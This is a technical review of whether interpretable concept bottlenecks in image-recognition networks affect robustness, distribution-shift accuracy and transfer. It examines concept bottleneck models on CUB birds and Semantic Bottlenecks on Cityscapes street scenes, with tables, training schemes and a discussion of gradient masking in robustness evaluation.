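# Do interpretable bottlenecks make deep vision models less robust or less general?

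## What an interpretable bottleneck is and what it might cost

An interpretable bottleneck is a narrow layer inside an image-recognition network. Each of its outputs stands for something a person can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing or a bone spur in an x-ray, and the layers after it receive only these outputs. Researchers build such layers so that a user can check what a model has detected before relying on its answer. Many of these models classify almost as accurately as ordinary networks on the test images that came with their training data. It is much less clear how well they handle images from other sources, images deliberately altered to cause errors, or new tasks.

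### Channels, alignment and narrowing

A deep network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers or, in a convolutional network, a stack of activation maps that cover the image. Each of these numbers or maps is a channel. Ordinary training does not require any channel to represent a specific concept, so a wheel may produce a pattern across hundreds of channels, each of which also responds to other things. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, name such distributed representations as a main reason deep networks are hard to inspect. Alignment is the degree to which a single channel responds to a single human-recognisable concept. It depends on how a layer divides its information among channels, so rotating the representation (replacing the channels with mixtures of them) can destroy alignment without losing any information.

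A model with a bottleneck has the form

ŷ = h(b(φ(x))).

Here x is the image and φ is the backbone, a pretrained network that turns the image into d features. The bottleneck b maps those features to k channels, with k far smaller than d, and h computes the output ŷ from the k channels alone. Losch and colleagues reduced 4,096 channels to about 20 in one case. They treat narrowing and alignment as separate goals, and note that a layer can become less distributed without becoming narrower. A loss of robustness in a finished model could therefore come from either narrowing or alignment.

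### Three ways to build a bottleneck

The most direct way to make a bottleneck interpretable is to supervise each channel. Annotators mark which concepts appear in a set of images, and training penalises differences between each channel's output and its label. The annotated images can come from a different dataset than the task's. Losch and colleagues, for example, trained their concept channels on a separate collection of labelled parts and materials, then trained the later layers on street scenes.

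A second method penalises the network for spreading information across channels and needs no concept labels. In one version, Losch and colleagues apply a softmax, which turns the channel values at each image position into proportions that sum to one. They first divide the values by a temperature, which they lower from 1 to 0.01 during training, until almost all the weight at each position falls on one channel. Each channel then tends to specialise. A person still has to look at what each channel responds to and name it, and the penalty does not guarantee that a name exists.

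The third way leaves the backbone untouched. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) uses a frozen backbone to compute features for 50 pairs of images per concept, one image with the concept and one without. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups and uses the vector cᵢ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the direction for concept i. For a new image x, channel i takes the value ⟨φ(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖², the projection of the image's features φ(x) onto that direction. A sparse linear model predicts the class from these values. If a concept has no labelled examples, its direction can be computed from its name with the text encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space.

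Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid that adds a second predictor, fitted to the full feature vector, to make up for concepts missing from the list. It recovers most of the lost accuracy. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes such a residual connection as reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck constraint. Strictly, the hybrid has no bottleneck, because the whole feature vector reaches the output through the second predictor.

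### Concept bottleneck models and the CUB birds

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the supervised kind its standard form. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. They write it as f(g(x)), where g takes the image to k concept values and f takes those values to the class. A user can replace a predicted concept value by a corrected one before f computes the class; this is a concept intervention. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes for images x with concept labels c and class labels y:

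- Independent training fits g to predict c from x, and separately fits f to predict y from the true c. At test time f receives the predictions of g instead.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f on the values that g predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising the class loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses.

The weight λ sets how strongly the concept labels constrain the channels. At zero they have no influence, and as λ grows the joint model approaches the sequential one. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that independent training creates a mismatch, because f learns from correct concept values but later has to work with noisy ones. Joint training usually gives the best class accuracy, but it lets g distort the concepts to improve class prediction. According to Sinha and colleagues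 in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022), sequential training leads to more robust concept learning.

Much of this research uses one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers without birding expertise supplied the labels, and they often disagreed. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every bird of a species the majority label for that species, and kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species share. As a result, two training photographs of the same species have identical concept labels, even if the wing is hidden in one of them. A wing-colour channel can then lower its training loss by using anything in the picture that identifies the species.

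### Three outcomes that ordinary test accuracy leaves open

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model is trained on and those it is tested on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on shifted images from the same classes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes two common ways to measure it. Researchers either alter existing test images, for example by adding noise, or collect new ones under a different protocol. The usual worry is that a model relies on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not in general. In the standard example, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a network that recognises cows on grassland fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

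Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand input changes chosen to make it fail. Given an input x, an attack searches for a perturbation δ, no larger than a stated size ε, that makes the model misclassify x + δ. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under that attack. The figure means little unless the attack and ε are stated. A weak attack misses perturbations that would have caused errors, so it overestimates the model's robustness.

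Transfer is the reuse of a trained representation on a new dataset or task. Researchers usually measure it by keeping the representation fixed, training only a new final layer on the new labels, and reporting the accuracy. For a bottleneck, this tests whether k channels chosen for classifying birds, for example, contain enough information to tell apart flowers or cars.

An ordinary test set comes from the same distribution as the training images. It contains no shifted images and almost no adversarial ones, and its labels cover only the information that the original task needs. A deeper problem is underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues' term for when one training procedure can return many models that have equal test accuracy but behave very differently elsewhere. They found such differences even between models with the same architecture and data that differed only in arbitrary choices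 such as the random seed. Other failures come from the data, as with a skin-lesion classifier they cite that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. This cue raises test accuracy but is absent in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model may also score well on one shifted test set by accident and still fail on the next. Matching a rival's accuracy on the ordinary test therefore doesn't establish that a bottleneck model is as robust, and neither does one good score on a shifted test set.

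### A worked example

Suppose a model must tell apart two equally common bird species from two cues whose errors are independent. Wing colour indicates the right species in 90% of photographs, regardless of where they were taken. The background indicates the right species in 95% of the training photographs but only 50% after a distribution shift, which is no better than chance. The most accurate rule on the training distribution follows the background whenever the cues disagree, so it scores 95% on the ordinary test and 50% after the shift. A model whose bottleneck passes only wing colour scores 90% on both, which is 5 points lower on the ordinary test and 40 points higher after the shift.

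Now suppose the discarded cue is bill shape, which is right 95% of the time both before and after the shift. The unrestricted model scores 95% in both settings and the bottleneck scores 90%, so discarding the cue lowers accuracy without making the model more robust. The scores on the ordinary test are the same as in the background example, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the layer had removed a cue that fails after the shift or a reliable one.

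Both versions assume that the wing-colour channel responds to the wing. But the channel is the output of a trained network, and if dark-winged birds mostly stand in front of water in the training photographs, water may be enough to activate it. Suppose the channel follows the background on a random half of the images and the wing on the other half. Ordinary accuracy rises to 92.5%, the average of 95% and 90%, while accuracy after the shift drops to 70%. If the channel follows the background on every image, the scores are 95% and 50%, and the protection is gone even though the channel is still labelled "wing colour". Checking the concept predictions may not reveal this, because, as Koh and colleagues concede, a model with spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

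### Two rival expectations

A bottleneck might filter out harmful variation. Koh and colleagues make this argument for bird classification. A species may appear mostly against one background, but several species have black wings, so a black-wing channel learns from photographs with several backgrounds and should depend less on any one of them. They do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust, and they say that whether a given set helps depends on the distribution shift.

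On the other hand, the layer may discard useful information or make the output depend too heavily on a few channels. The loss of information is easy to observe on ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% when Yuksekgonul and colleagues forced the prediction through 170 general visual concepts. Using 527 concepts chosen for the classes and encoded from text raised it to 60.0%. In their test on skin lesions, a bottleneck of eight clinical concepts reduced the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect, only from 0.963 to 0.947. How much a bottleneck discards evidently depends on the concept list and the task. When the output depends on only a few channels, each has more influence, so an attacker who can flip one or two may be able to change the predicted class.

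Published results on adversarial attacks are mixed. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two studies. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) reported higher adversarial accuracy for concept bottlenecks under weak to moderate attacks and credited the filtering. Sinha and colleagues found that the concept values themselves were unstable and saw the concept layer as a new place to attack. These findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the first group judged robustness by the final class and the second looked at the concepts.

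### What a fair comparison needs

The first requirement is a matched baseline, a comparison model with the same backbone, data and training that differs only in the bottleneck. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the backbone matters. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its best bottleneck model on a strong recent backbone reached 96.14% accuracy. A plain linear classifier reached 96.56% on the same backbone and 91.30% on an older ResNet-50. The bottleneck model is therefore 0.42 points worse than the linear classifier on the same backbone, but would look almost five points better if compared with the one on ResNet-50.

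The second requirement is a control model with an equally narrow layer whose channels are not aligned with concepts. This separates the effect of having few channels from the effect of giving them meanings. Koh and colleagues trained this control, a model with no narrow layer, and a multitask model that learns the concept labels as a side task but does not have to base its prediction on them. They used CUB and a set of knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, where the target was a severity grade from 0 to 3.

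| Model | Narrow layer | Concept labels | CUB error | Knee x-ray error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | no | no | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Narrow, unaligned | yes | no | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Multitask | no forced route | yes | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| CBM, joint | yes | yes | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| CBM, sequential | yes | yes | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| CBM, independent | yes | yes | 24.0% | 0.435 |

On the bird images, narrowing alone changed the error by 0.2 points, which is within the variation between random seeds. Tying the channels to concepts added 2.4 points in joint training and more than 6 in the other two schemes. Without the narrow control, this increase would have looked like an effect of having fewer channels. On the x-rays, the joint and sequential CBMs had the lowest error, but the multitask model achieved much of the same improvement with no bottleneck. Concept labels are extra training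 data, so a baseline trained without them is not fully matched. All these figures come from ordinary test images, and any test on shifted images, under attack or in transfer needs the same controls.

A further check replaces the concept names with nonsense. Tapli and colleagues ran it on CBMs that use linear maps both from features to concepts and from concepts to classes. Two linear maps in a row amount to one, W₂W₁φ(x) = Wφ(x), so such a model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on the backbone's features. With random letter strings as "concepts", it still exceeded 85% accuracy on the ImageNet subset. There were 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so the layer was not a bottleneck in terms of channel count. When they added a non-linear step to the concept predictor, nonsense concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. If a model does equally well with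 meaningless concepts, its accuracy comes from something else in the channels. This problem is related to leakage, in which concept values carry information beyond the concepts themselves.

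## Semantic Bottlenecks in street-scene segmentation

Losch and colleagues inserted bottlenecks of a few dozen channels into networks that normally use thousands. The networks perform semantic segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel of an image. Their dataset, Cityscapes, has 2,975 training images and 500 held-out validation images of street scenes, with 19 classes such as road, building, person and car. They call the inserted layer a Semantic Bottleneck. Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) had already used the name in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, for a point in a model where natural language expresses the whole content of the image.

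The standard score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union (IoU) for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assigned to it, divided by the number that either assigned to it. Suppose a bus covers 100 pixels and the network labels 100 pixels as bus, 80 of them correctly. The two sets of bus pixels share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 67%. The mIoU is the average over the 19 classes, so a rare class such as motorbike counts as much as road. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, depends mostly on the classes that cover the most pixels.

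### Seventy channels for parts and materials

The experiments use two networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet. Both build on ResNet-101, whose residual blocks add their input to their output. These shortcuts could carry information past a narrow layer, so Losch and colleagues place the bottleneck between two stages (groups of blocks), where no shortcut bypasses it.

The supervised version has 70 channels, 11 for materials such as metal and brick and 59 for parts such as a car's wheel or a building's roof. Losch and colleagues picked these concepts by hand from the 377 in Broden+, a collection of images with pixel-level labels. They left out whole objects such as cars. *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, an earlier preprint by Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), explains that channels on the same level as the Cityscapes classes would merely shift the segmentation task to an earlier layer.

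At each position of the feature map, the bottleneck layer computes c = Wx + b, where x holds the features from the previous layer and c holds the 70 concept values. Training on Broden+ sets W and b while the earlier layers stay fixed. The later layers then train on Cityscapes for 60 epochs (passes through the data), with the earlier layers, W and b all fixed.

The bottleneck passes unbounded concept values to the later layers. Applying a softmax to these values cut mIoU from 74.7% to 43.0% in a PSPNet whose bottleneck followed the pyramid module, which pools features at several scales. A drop this large suggests that the later layers rely on the size of the values as well as on which concept is strongest, which could allow leakage.

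### One active channel per position

The unsupervised version, whose softmax temperature falls during training, learns on Cityscapes together with the later layers. At each position, channel k outputs

zₖ = exp(aₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/T),

where aₖ is its raw value and T is the temperature. If two channels have raw values of 2.0 and 1.9, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 52% and 48%. At a temperature of 0.01 the first channel's weight exceeds 99.99%. Over τ training steps the temperature falls as

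T(t) = 0.01 + 0.99 (1 − t/τ)¹⁰,

so it is down to about 0.36 after a tenth of the steps and 0.011 halfway through. (The published formula has the starting temperature of 1 as its first term. This must be a slip, because the temperature would then never fall below 1.)

At test time an argmax replaces the softmax, so the channel with the largest value becomes 1 and all others become 0. The layer can also have several groups of channels, with one active channel in each. For example, a 2×50 layer has two groups of 50 channels.

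Switching to argmax also shows whether information is still spread across channels. Losch and colleagues compared the falling temperature with a penalty on the entropy of the channel weights, which is high when the weights are even. Only the falling temperature produced channels that could work alone. For a 2×50 layer at stage4 of PSPNet, argmax lowered mIoU from 75.8% to 75.5% after training with a falling temperature, but from 76.0% to 25.8% after training with the entropy penalty.

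### Accuracy on ordinary street scenes

The table gives mIoU on the Cityscapes validation set. For the unsupervised version, it gives the result for the best size that Losch and colleagues tried at each location.

| Location | Channels before the bottleneck | PSPNet, 70 supervised | PSPNet, unsupervised | MS-OCRNet, 70 supervised | MS-OCRNet, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | 77.6% | 77.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
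| stage3 | 512 | 76.4% | 73.3% (4×50) | 78.2% | 77.4% (4×50) |
| stage4 | 1,024 | 77.4% | 75.5% (2×50) | 77.8% | 77.5% (2×10) |
| stage5 | 2,048 | – | – | 77.3% | 78.0% (2×50) |
| Pyramid module | 4,096 | 74.7% | 77.5% (1×50) | – | – |

PSPNet came within 0.2 points of its original score with 70 supervised channels at stage4, and within 0.1 points with a single choice among 50 channels after the pyramid module. MS-OCRNet lost at least 1.4 points with supervised channels and 1.6 with unsupervised ones. The largest losses came at stage3 of PSPNet, where the network scored only 71.7% with a 2×50 unsupervised layer and 73.3% with a 4×50 layer. Losch and colleagues suspect that features this early in the network are hard to disentangle. In MS-OCRNet, though, a 4×50 layer at the same stage lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

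The smallest gaps in the table mean little because Losch and colleagues give only one score per configuration, without repeated runs. The best sizes are also those that scored highest on the same validation images used for the reported results. After the pyramid module, a 2×50 layer scored 75.6%, almost two points below the 1×50 layer, although two groups of channels can represent everything that one can. Differences of that size can evidently come from training rather than capacity.

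The baselines are not fully matched either. They trained for 200 epochs, while the later layers of the supervised networks trained for another 60 after that. The preprint controls better for this extra training. Without a bottleneck, 10,000 further training steps lowered PSPNet's mIoU from 78.5% to 76.2%. A network with 70 supervised channels at stage4 also reached 76.2%, so the bottleneck did not lower mIoU in that comparison.

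The accuracy results lack a control with equally few channels but no alignment. Losch and colleagues did train plain narrow layers, but they report only how stable those layers' alignment was. The experiments therefore cannot separate accuracy lost to narrowing from accuracy lost to alignment.

### How much a one-hot layer can carry

A choice among K channels carries at most log₂(K) bits. That is about 5.6 bits per position for a 1×50 layer and 11.3 bits for a 2×50 layer. Channels that never become active lower the limit further. In MS-OCRNet's best unsupervised layer, only 23 of the 100 channels were ever active on the validation images. Even if they were split 12 and 11 between the two groups, they would allow only 132 combinations, or about 7 bits. The supervised layer has no comparable limit. Its 70 values take up 1,120 bits per position if stored as 16-bit numbers.

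PSPNet needs only 5.6 bits per position, but telling 19 classes apart takes no more than log₂(19), or about 4.2 bits. A layer just before the final classifier can therefore pass on a rough class label for each position and have capacity to spare. The limit also applies to each position separately, so a 1×50 layer on a map of 90 by 90 positions could carry up to 46,000 bits about an image. By comparison, the 112 attributes of a bird CBM amount to at most 112 bits if each is a plain yes or no.

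Low capacity alone does not make a network robust. It limits how many codes the layer can produce, but an attacker only has to turn one code into another. All layers before the bottleneck also keep their weights from the original network, so a channel can inherit any spurious cue that those layers already use.

### Scoring alignment with AUiC

To measure how well channels match concepts, Losch and colleagues devised the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC), which builds on an earlier method called Network Dissection. The calculation has four steps:

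1. Choose a threshold θ and mark every position where the channel's activation exceeds it. This gives a mask M.
2. Compare M with the mask L of a labelled concept. The score is ½ (|M∩L| / |M∪L| + |M̄∩L̄| / |M̄∪L̄|), where M̄ and L̄ are the positions outside the masks. Each count is a sum over the whole dataset.
3. Find the threshold and the concept that give the channel its highest score, m.
4. For every cut-off ξ from 0.5 to 1, compute the share of channels whose m is at least ξ. The AUiC is the average of these shares.

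Losch and colleagues also call the score in step 2 an mIoU, but it averages over the inside and outside of one concept instead of over the 19 classes. The outside term helps with small concepts. Hair covers an average of only about 94 pixels per image, so a few stray pixels greatly lower its plain IoU. By plain IoU, the best match for a channel trained to detect hair was "torso", at 0.07. With the outside term, the channel scored 0.55 for hair. However, a blank mask scores almost 0.5 on any small concept, because its IoU for the outside is almost 1. Scores only slightly above 0.5 therefore indicate weak alignment, so the average in step 4 starts at 0.5.

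The AUiC is the mean of the channels' contributions. A channel contributes 2m − 1 if m, the score of its best match, is above 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The best match for the hair channel was "person", at 0.57, so the channel contributes 0.14. A channel can therefore contribute to the AUiC even when its best match is not the concept it is named after.

On the 19 Cityscapes classes, unsupervised bottlenecks raised the AUiC of late layers from about 0.1 to 0.6, consistent with the "up to six-fold" gain that Losch and colleagues claim. The rise at stage4 was larger, from 0.05 to almost 0.6. Supervised bottlenecks did best on Broden, a dataset with labels for 729 concepts, where late-layer scores rose from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2. At stage3, only the supervised version improved alignment.

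The most accurate network was not always the best aligned. Losch and colleagues computed the AUiC for one unsupervised layer per location, chosen as a compromise between accuracy and alignment. In PSPNet, these layers included a 1×50 layer at stage4, with an mIoU of 72.4%, and a 2×10 layer after the pyramid module, with 75.4%, but not the 1×50 layer that reached 77.5%.

Many unsupervised channels also represent the output classes. At stage5 of MS-OCRNet, one channel marks road, another buildings, and others persons, riders, and bicycles or motorcycles. The supervised version deliberately avoids such channels, which can show a user that the network has detected a rider but not which parts of the picture led to that detection.

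A further measure, stability, describes how little a channel's match depends on the threshold θ. Unsupervised channels scored about 0.94, while ordinary and supervised ones stayed below 0.1. The high score follows directly from the encoding, because an output that is always 0 or 1 gives the same mask at every threshold in between. It is therefore not evidence that the output is robust to changes in the image.

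### Whether the concepts matter for accuracy

If the later layers depended on what the channels mean, concepts unrelated to streets should give poor results. Losch and colleagues tested this by placing 6 to 86 supervised channels after PSPNet's pyramid module. They chose the concepts either by hand from those relevant to streets or at random from the rest. Relevant concepts gave higher pixel accuracy when there were few channels. In the preprint, this advantage was greatest below about 60 concepts and negligible at 86. With enough channels, almost any varied set of concepts seems to preserve the information the later layers use. Similarly, Tapli and colleagues found in their nonsense-concept check that meaningless channels still supported high accuracy.

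Pixel accuracy may hide part of the difference, though. The preprint gives both measures for supervised layers of several sizes after the pyramid module:

| Channels | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 377 | 76.4% | 95.7% |
| 162 | 76.0% | 95.7% |
| 70 | 72.8% | 94.3% |
| 36 | 65.1% | 93.3% |
| 6 | 26.0% | 82.1% |

Reducing the number of channels from 377 to 36 lowered pixel accuracy by only 2.4 points but mIoU by 11.3 points. Two sets of 86 concepts could therefore have nearly equal pixel accuracy but differ considerably on rare classes.

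### Removing the evidence for a class

The preprint also shows how strongly a class can depend on a few channels. Losch and colleagues set all positive values in the building-related channels to zero and ran the later layers again. With the bottleneck at stage4, the IoU fell from 91.4% to 0% for buildings and from 51.4% to 2.8% for walls. Removing the car-related evidence reduced the IoU to 0% for cars and from 81.1% to 5.6% for trucks. With the bottleneck after the pyramid module, the same interventions left the IoU at 25.5% for buildings and 25.7% for cars.

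Losch (2024), in *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations*, intervened differently, by setting the channels to a low value from their usual range. With the bottleneck after the pyramid module, this mainly affected the class that the concepts belong to. At stage4, lowering the car-related channels also harmed many other classes, including sidewalk. The supervised PSPNet is therefore more accurate with its bottleneck at stage4, but a disturbance there affects more classes.

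These experiments help users check that the network relies on its concepts sensibly. They also suggest that an attack could do the most damage to the segmentation of buildings, which have only five part channels. But Losch changed the channels directly, whereas an attacker can change only the image, so the experiments do not show how large an image perturbation would be needed to suppress the same channels.

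The spread across classes comes from the later layers, which can combine the 70 values in complicated ways. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos, Fong and colleagues, 2020) restricts this stage too. Its model rates how scenic a landscape is, and a second bottleneck layer gathers the model's attributes into small groups before they affect the rating.

### No tests on shifted or attacked images

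All the segmentation scores come from the Cityscapes validation set, which belongs to the same dataset as the training images. Broden+ supplied the images for training the concept channels, and Broden supplied the labels for scoring alignment. Most Broden+ images look unlike Cityscapes, so the supervised layer is trained on one dataset and used on another. But Losch and colleagues report no segmentation results for street scenes from another source, corrupted images or adversarial images, and they did not reuse a trained bottleneck for another task.

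Researchers were already running such tests on ordinary segmentation networks. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) appeared two years before the preprint, and *On the Structures of Representation for the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2020) studies corrupted input. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes an attack especially relevant to traffic, which removes chosen classes from the output and fills the gaps with nearby labels, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

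The same review of earlier work reports that networks with residual connections withstood attacks better than VGG networks, even though VGG networks have far larger capacity. Processing images at several scales also improved robustness. PSPNet and MS-OCRNet both have residual connections, and MS-OCRNet also processes images at several scales. A robustness test of Semantic Bottlenecks would therefore have to compare each network with its own unmodified version. Otherwise, the effect of the architecture could be mistaken for an effect of the bottleneck.

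### Why an ordinary attack would appear to fail on argmax

Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss, which measures how the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. For segmentation, *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) uses the cross-entropy loss averaged over all pixels. An attack repeatedly computes the gradient of this loss and moves the image a small step in the direction that increases the loss.

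In a network with a one-hot bottleneck, the gradient is a product of three factors:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂a · ∂a/∂x.

Here x is the image, a the raw channel values, z the one-hot code and L the loss. The code stays constant until a different channel has the largest value, so the middle factor is zero everywhere except at an exact tie, where it is undefined. Because nothing bypasses the bottleneck, the whole gradient is zero. With no direction to follow, the attack leaves the image unchanged or, at best, changes it at random. Accuracy under attack then looks almost as high as ordinary accuracy.

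A harmful perturbation can still exist. Suppose the two leading channels have values of 2.00 and 1.95. A perturbation that raises the second by 0.06 switches the code completely, but the gradient at the original image is zero. The attack fails because it cannot find the perturbation, a problem known as gradient masking.

Restoring the training-time softmax may not give an attacker usable gradients. With two channels, the leading channel's weight p has slope p(1 − p)/T. For a gap of 0.5 between the raw values, the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at a temperature of 0.01, which is too small to use, and 0.24 at a temperature of 1. An attacker could compute gradients through a softmax at a higher temperature, then check whether the resulting image also fools the argmax network. The attacker could also push a chosen channel's raw value above the leading channel's, or use an attack that needs only the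 network's outputs. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* also considers attacks on internal representations. Attacking the supervised bottleneck requires none of these adjustments, because its output is a linear function of the features and gradients pass through it normally.

The result of such a test would depend on how wide the leading channel's margin over the others is on real images, which Losch and colleagues do not report. A small perturbation leaves the code unchanged if the margin is wide, so the later layers receive the same input as before. If the margin is narrow, even a tiny change can replace one code with another, and the later layers then receive the full difference between the two.

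### Robustness in Losch's dissertation

Losch, who defended his dissertation in April 2025, works on both adversarial robustness and Semantic Bottlenecks, but in separate parts. The first part looks for cheaper ways to make networks robust. One is to train on perturbed versions of only some of the images. Another is to control the Lipschitz constant K of a network f, a number for which

‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖

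holds for every image x and perturbation δ. If K is known, it limits how far any perturbation of a given size can move the output, and this can guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

The second part covers how to build Semantic Bottlenecks, how to analyse errors with them and how much image classifiers depend on spatial information. The guarantee from the first part would not carry over directly to the one-hot version. When two channels are tied, an arbitrarily small change in the raw values can move the code by √2, so the argmax step has no finite Lipschitz constant K. The supervised layer has one because it is linear.

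For future work on Semantic Bottlenecks, Losch proposes placing several bottlenecks in one network, although his early attempts substantially lowered performance. For the one-hot version, he attributes the drop to limited capacity, especially at the edges of objects, where the code cannot express uncertainty. He suggests adding a parallel channel to express it. He also proposes studying causal relations between concepts. His suggestions do not mention attacks or distribution shift, and a search of later work found no robustness test of either version.

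## Concept bottlenecks when the background, hospital or dataset changes

Koh and colleagues ran one test on shifted images when they introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. They made TravelingBirds, a version of the CUB photographs in which the background identifies the species during training but misleads the model at test time. They cut each bird out of its photograph, using the outlines that come with CUB, and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. In training, each species had its own randomly chosen type of location. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, appeared on forest paths. For the test images, they shuffled the pairs, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead.

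### Class and concept errors on TravelingBirds

| Model | Class error, CUB | Class error, TravelingBirds | Increase | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | 45.2 | – | – |
| CBM, joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 28.3 | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| CBM, sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 25.3 | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| CBM, independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 24.2 | 3.4% | 7.2% |

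The standard model was the most accurate on ordinary CUB photographs and the least accurate on TravelingBirds, where its error was 13 to 14.5 points higher than that of the concept bottleneck models. This gap is far larger than the variation between random seeds. The standard model also has a 112-channel layer, but was trained without concept labels, so narrowing cannot explain the difference. The concept labels might explain it even without a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because they include no TravelingBirds result for the multitask model, which learns the same labels but has no bottleneck.

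The increases in error in the table are approximate because they compare models trained on two different sets of images. On TravelingBirds images with the training backgrounds, a model could identify every species from the background alone. The standard model would probably make fewer errors on those images than on CUB, so its true increase in error is probably larger than 45 points.

The CBMs still misidentified about half of the birds, and their concept errors roughly doubled. An error of 6.9% means almost 8 of the 112 concepts are wrong in an average image, compared with 3 or 4 on CUB. Even a model that marked every concept as absent would have an error of only about 10%, because absent concepts outnumber present ones by about nine to one.

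### Why shared concepts weaken the link with the background

The standard model can identify a species correctly in every training image using one simple rule, such as "forest path means cuckoo". A concept channel can rely on the background less easily, because the species that share its attribute each have a different type of location. Each attribute is shared by at least ten species, so a black-wing channel that responded only to forest paths would miss at least 90% of the species with black wings, while one that responded to the wing itself would work for all of them.

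The shortcut remains, though. Because all birds of a species have the same concept labels, a channel can still reach zero training error by memorising ten or more types of location. This may partly explain why the concept errors rose after the shuffle.

The test favours the bottleneck because Koh and colleagues planted a single cue and assigned it to species at random, so species that share an attribute have unrelated backgrounds. In real habitats, those species can share a background too. If most birds with webbed feet stand in water, sharing that concept across species does little to help the model separate the feet from the water.

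The concept labels are also unusually clean. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes how the original annotators rated their certainty about each attribute, but the majority labels discard these ratings. Each species also has the same attribute labels in training and testing. Koh and colleagues call the test a toy experiment, and they expect concept bottlenecks to have an advantage when the planted cue is more closely related to the class than to the concepts.

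### Accuracy after a shift and the size of the drop

On TravelingBirds, the sequential CBM's accuracy dropped less than the joint CBM's, but it made slightly more errors on the shifted images. The two measures can disagree much more than this. Suppose a shift lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 70% and model B's from 72% to 66%. B has the smaller drop, 6 points against 20, but A still classifies more of the shifted images correctly. A model that guesses at random between two classes has no drop, despite its low accuracy.

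A hospital choosing between A and B for the new images should compare the 70% and the 66% rather than the drops. The drop shows how much the ordinary test score overstates a model's performance on the new images. When an experimenter has planted a cue and reversed it, the drop also indicates how much the model relies on that cue.

Researchers usually judge robustness by how much accuracy drops from ordinary to shifted images, according to *ConceptScope* (2025), a method for finding biases in image datasets. Its comparison of 34 ImageNet models found that those with higher ordinary accuracy often had higher shifted accuracy too. A bottleneck that lowers ordinary accuracy will therefore probably lower shifted accuracy, unless it removes something harmful, and a small drop between the two isn't enough to show that it has.

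### Bottlenecks built from medical literature

Medical images bring a more practical version of the background problem, because a network can often tell which hospital or scanner an image came from. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built concept bottlenecks for chest X-rays and skin lesions and tested them on shifts of this kind. They call the models Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks, or KnoBo. The construction has three steps:

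1. A search program finds passages about the diagnoses in 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. The language model GPT-4 turns the passages into questions about an image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" Each question then serves as a new search query, until the list has 150 concepts.
2. A second language model reads the written report that accompanies each image in a separate collection and decides which concepts it implies. For each concept, a logistic regression on features from a frozen backbone learns to predict these labels.
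3. A linear layer computes the diagnosis from the 150 concept probabilities.

The third step also includes a penalty that keeps the weights medically plausible. For each concept c and diagnosis y, a language model assigns in advance the sign s that the weight w should have, either positive (s = +1) or negative (s = −1). The penalty is the average of |tanh(w) − s| over all pairs, so a weight with the wrong sign adds more to the penalty than one with the right sign.

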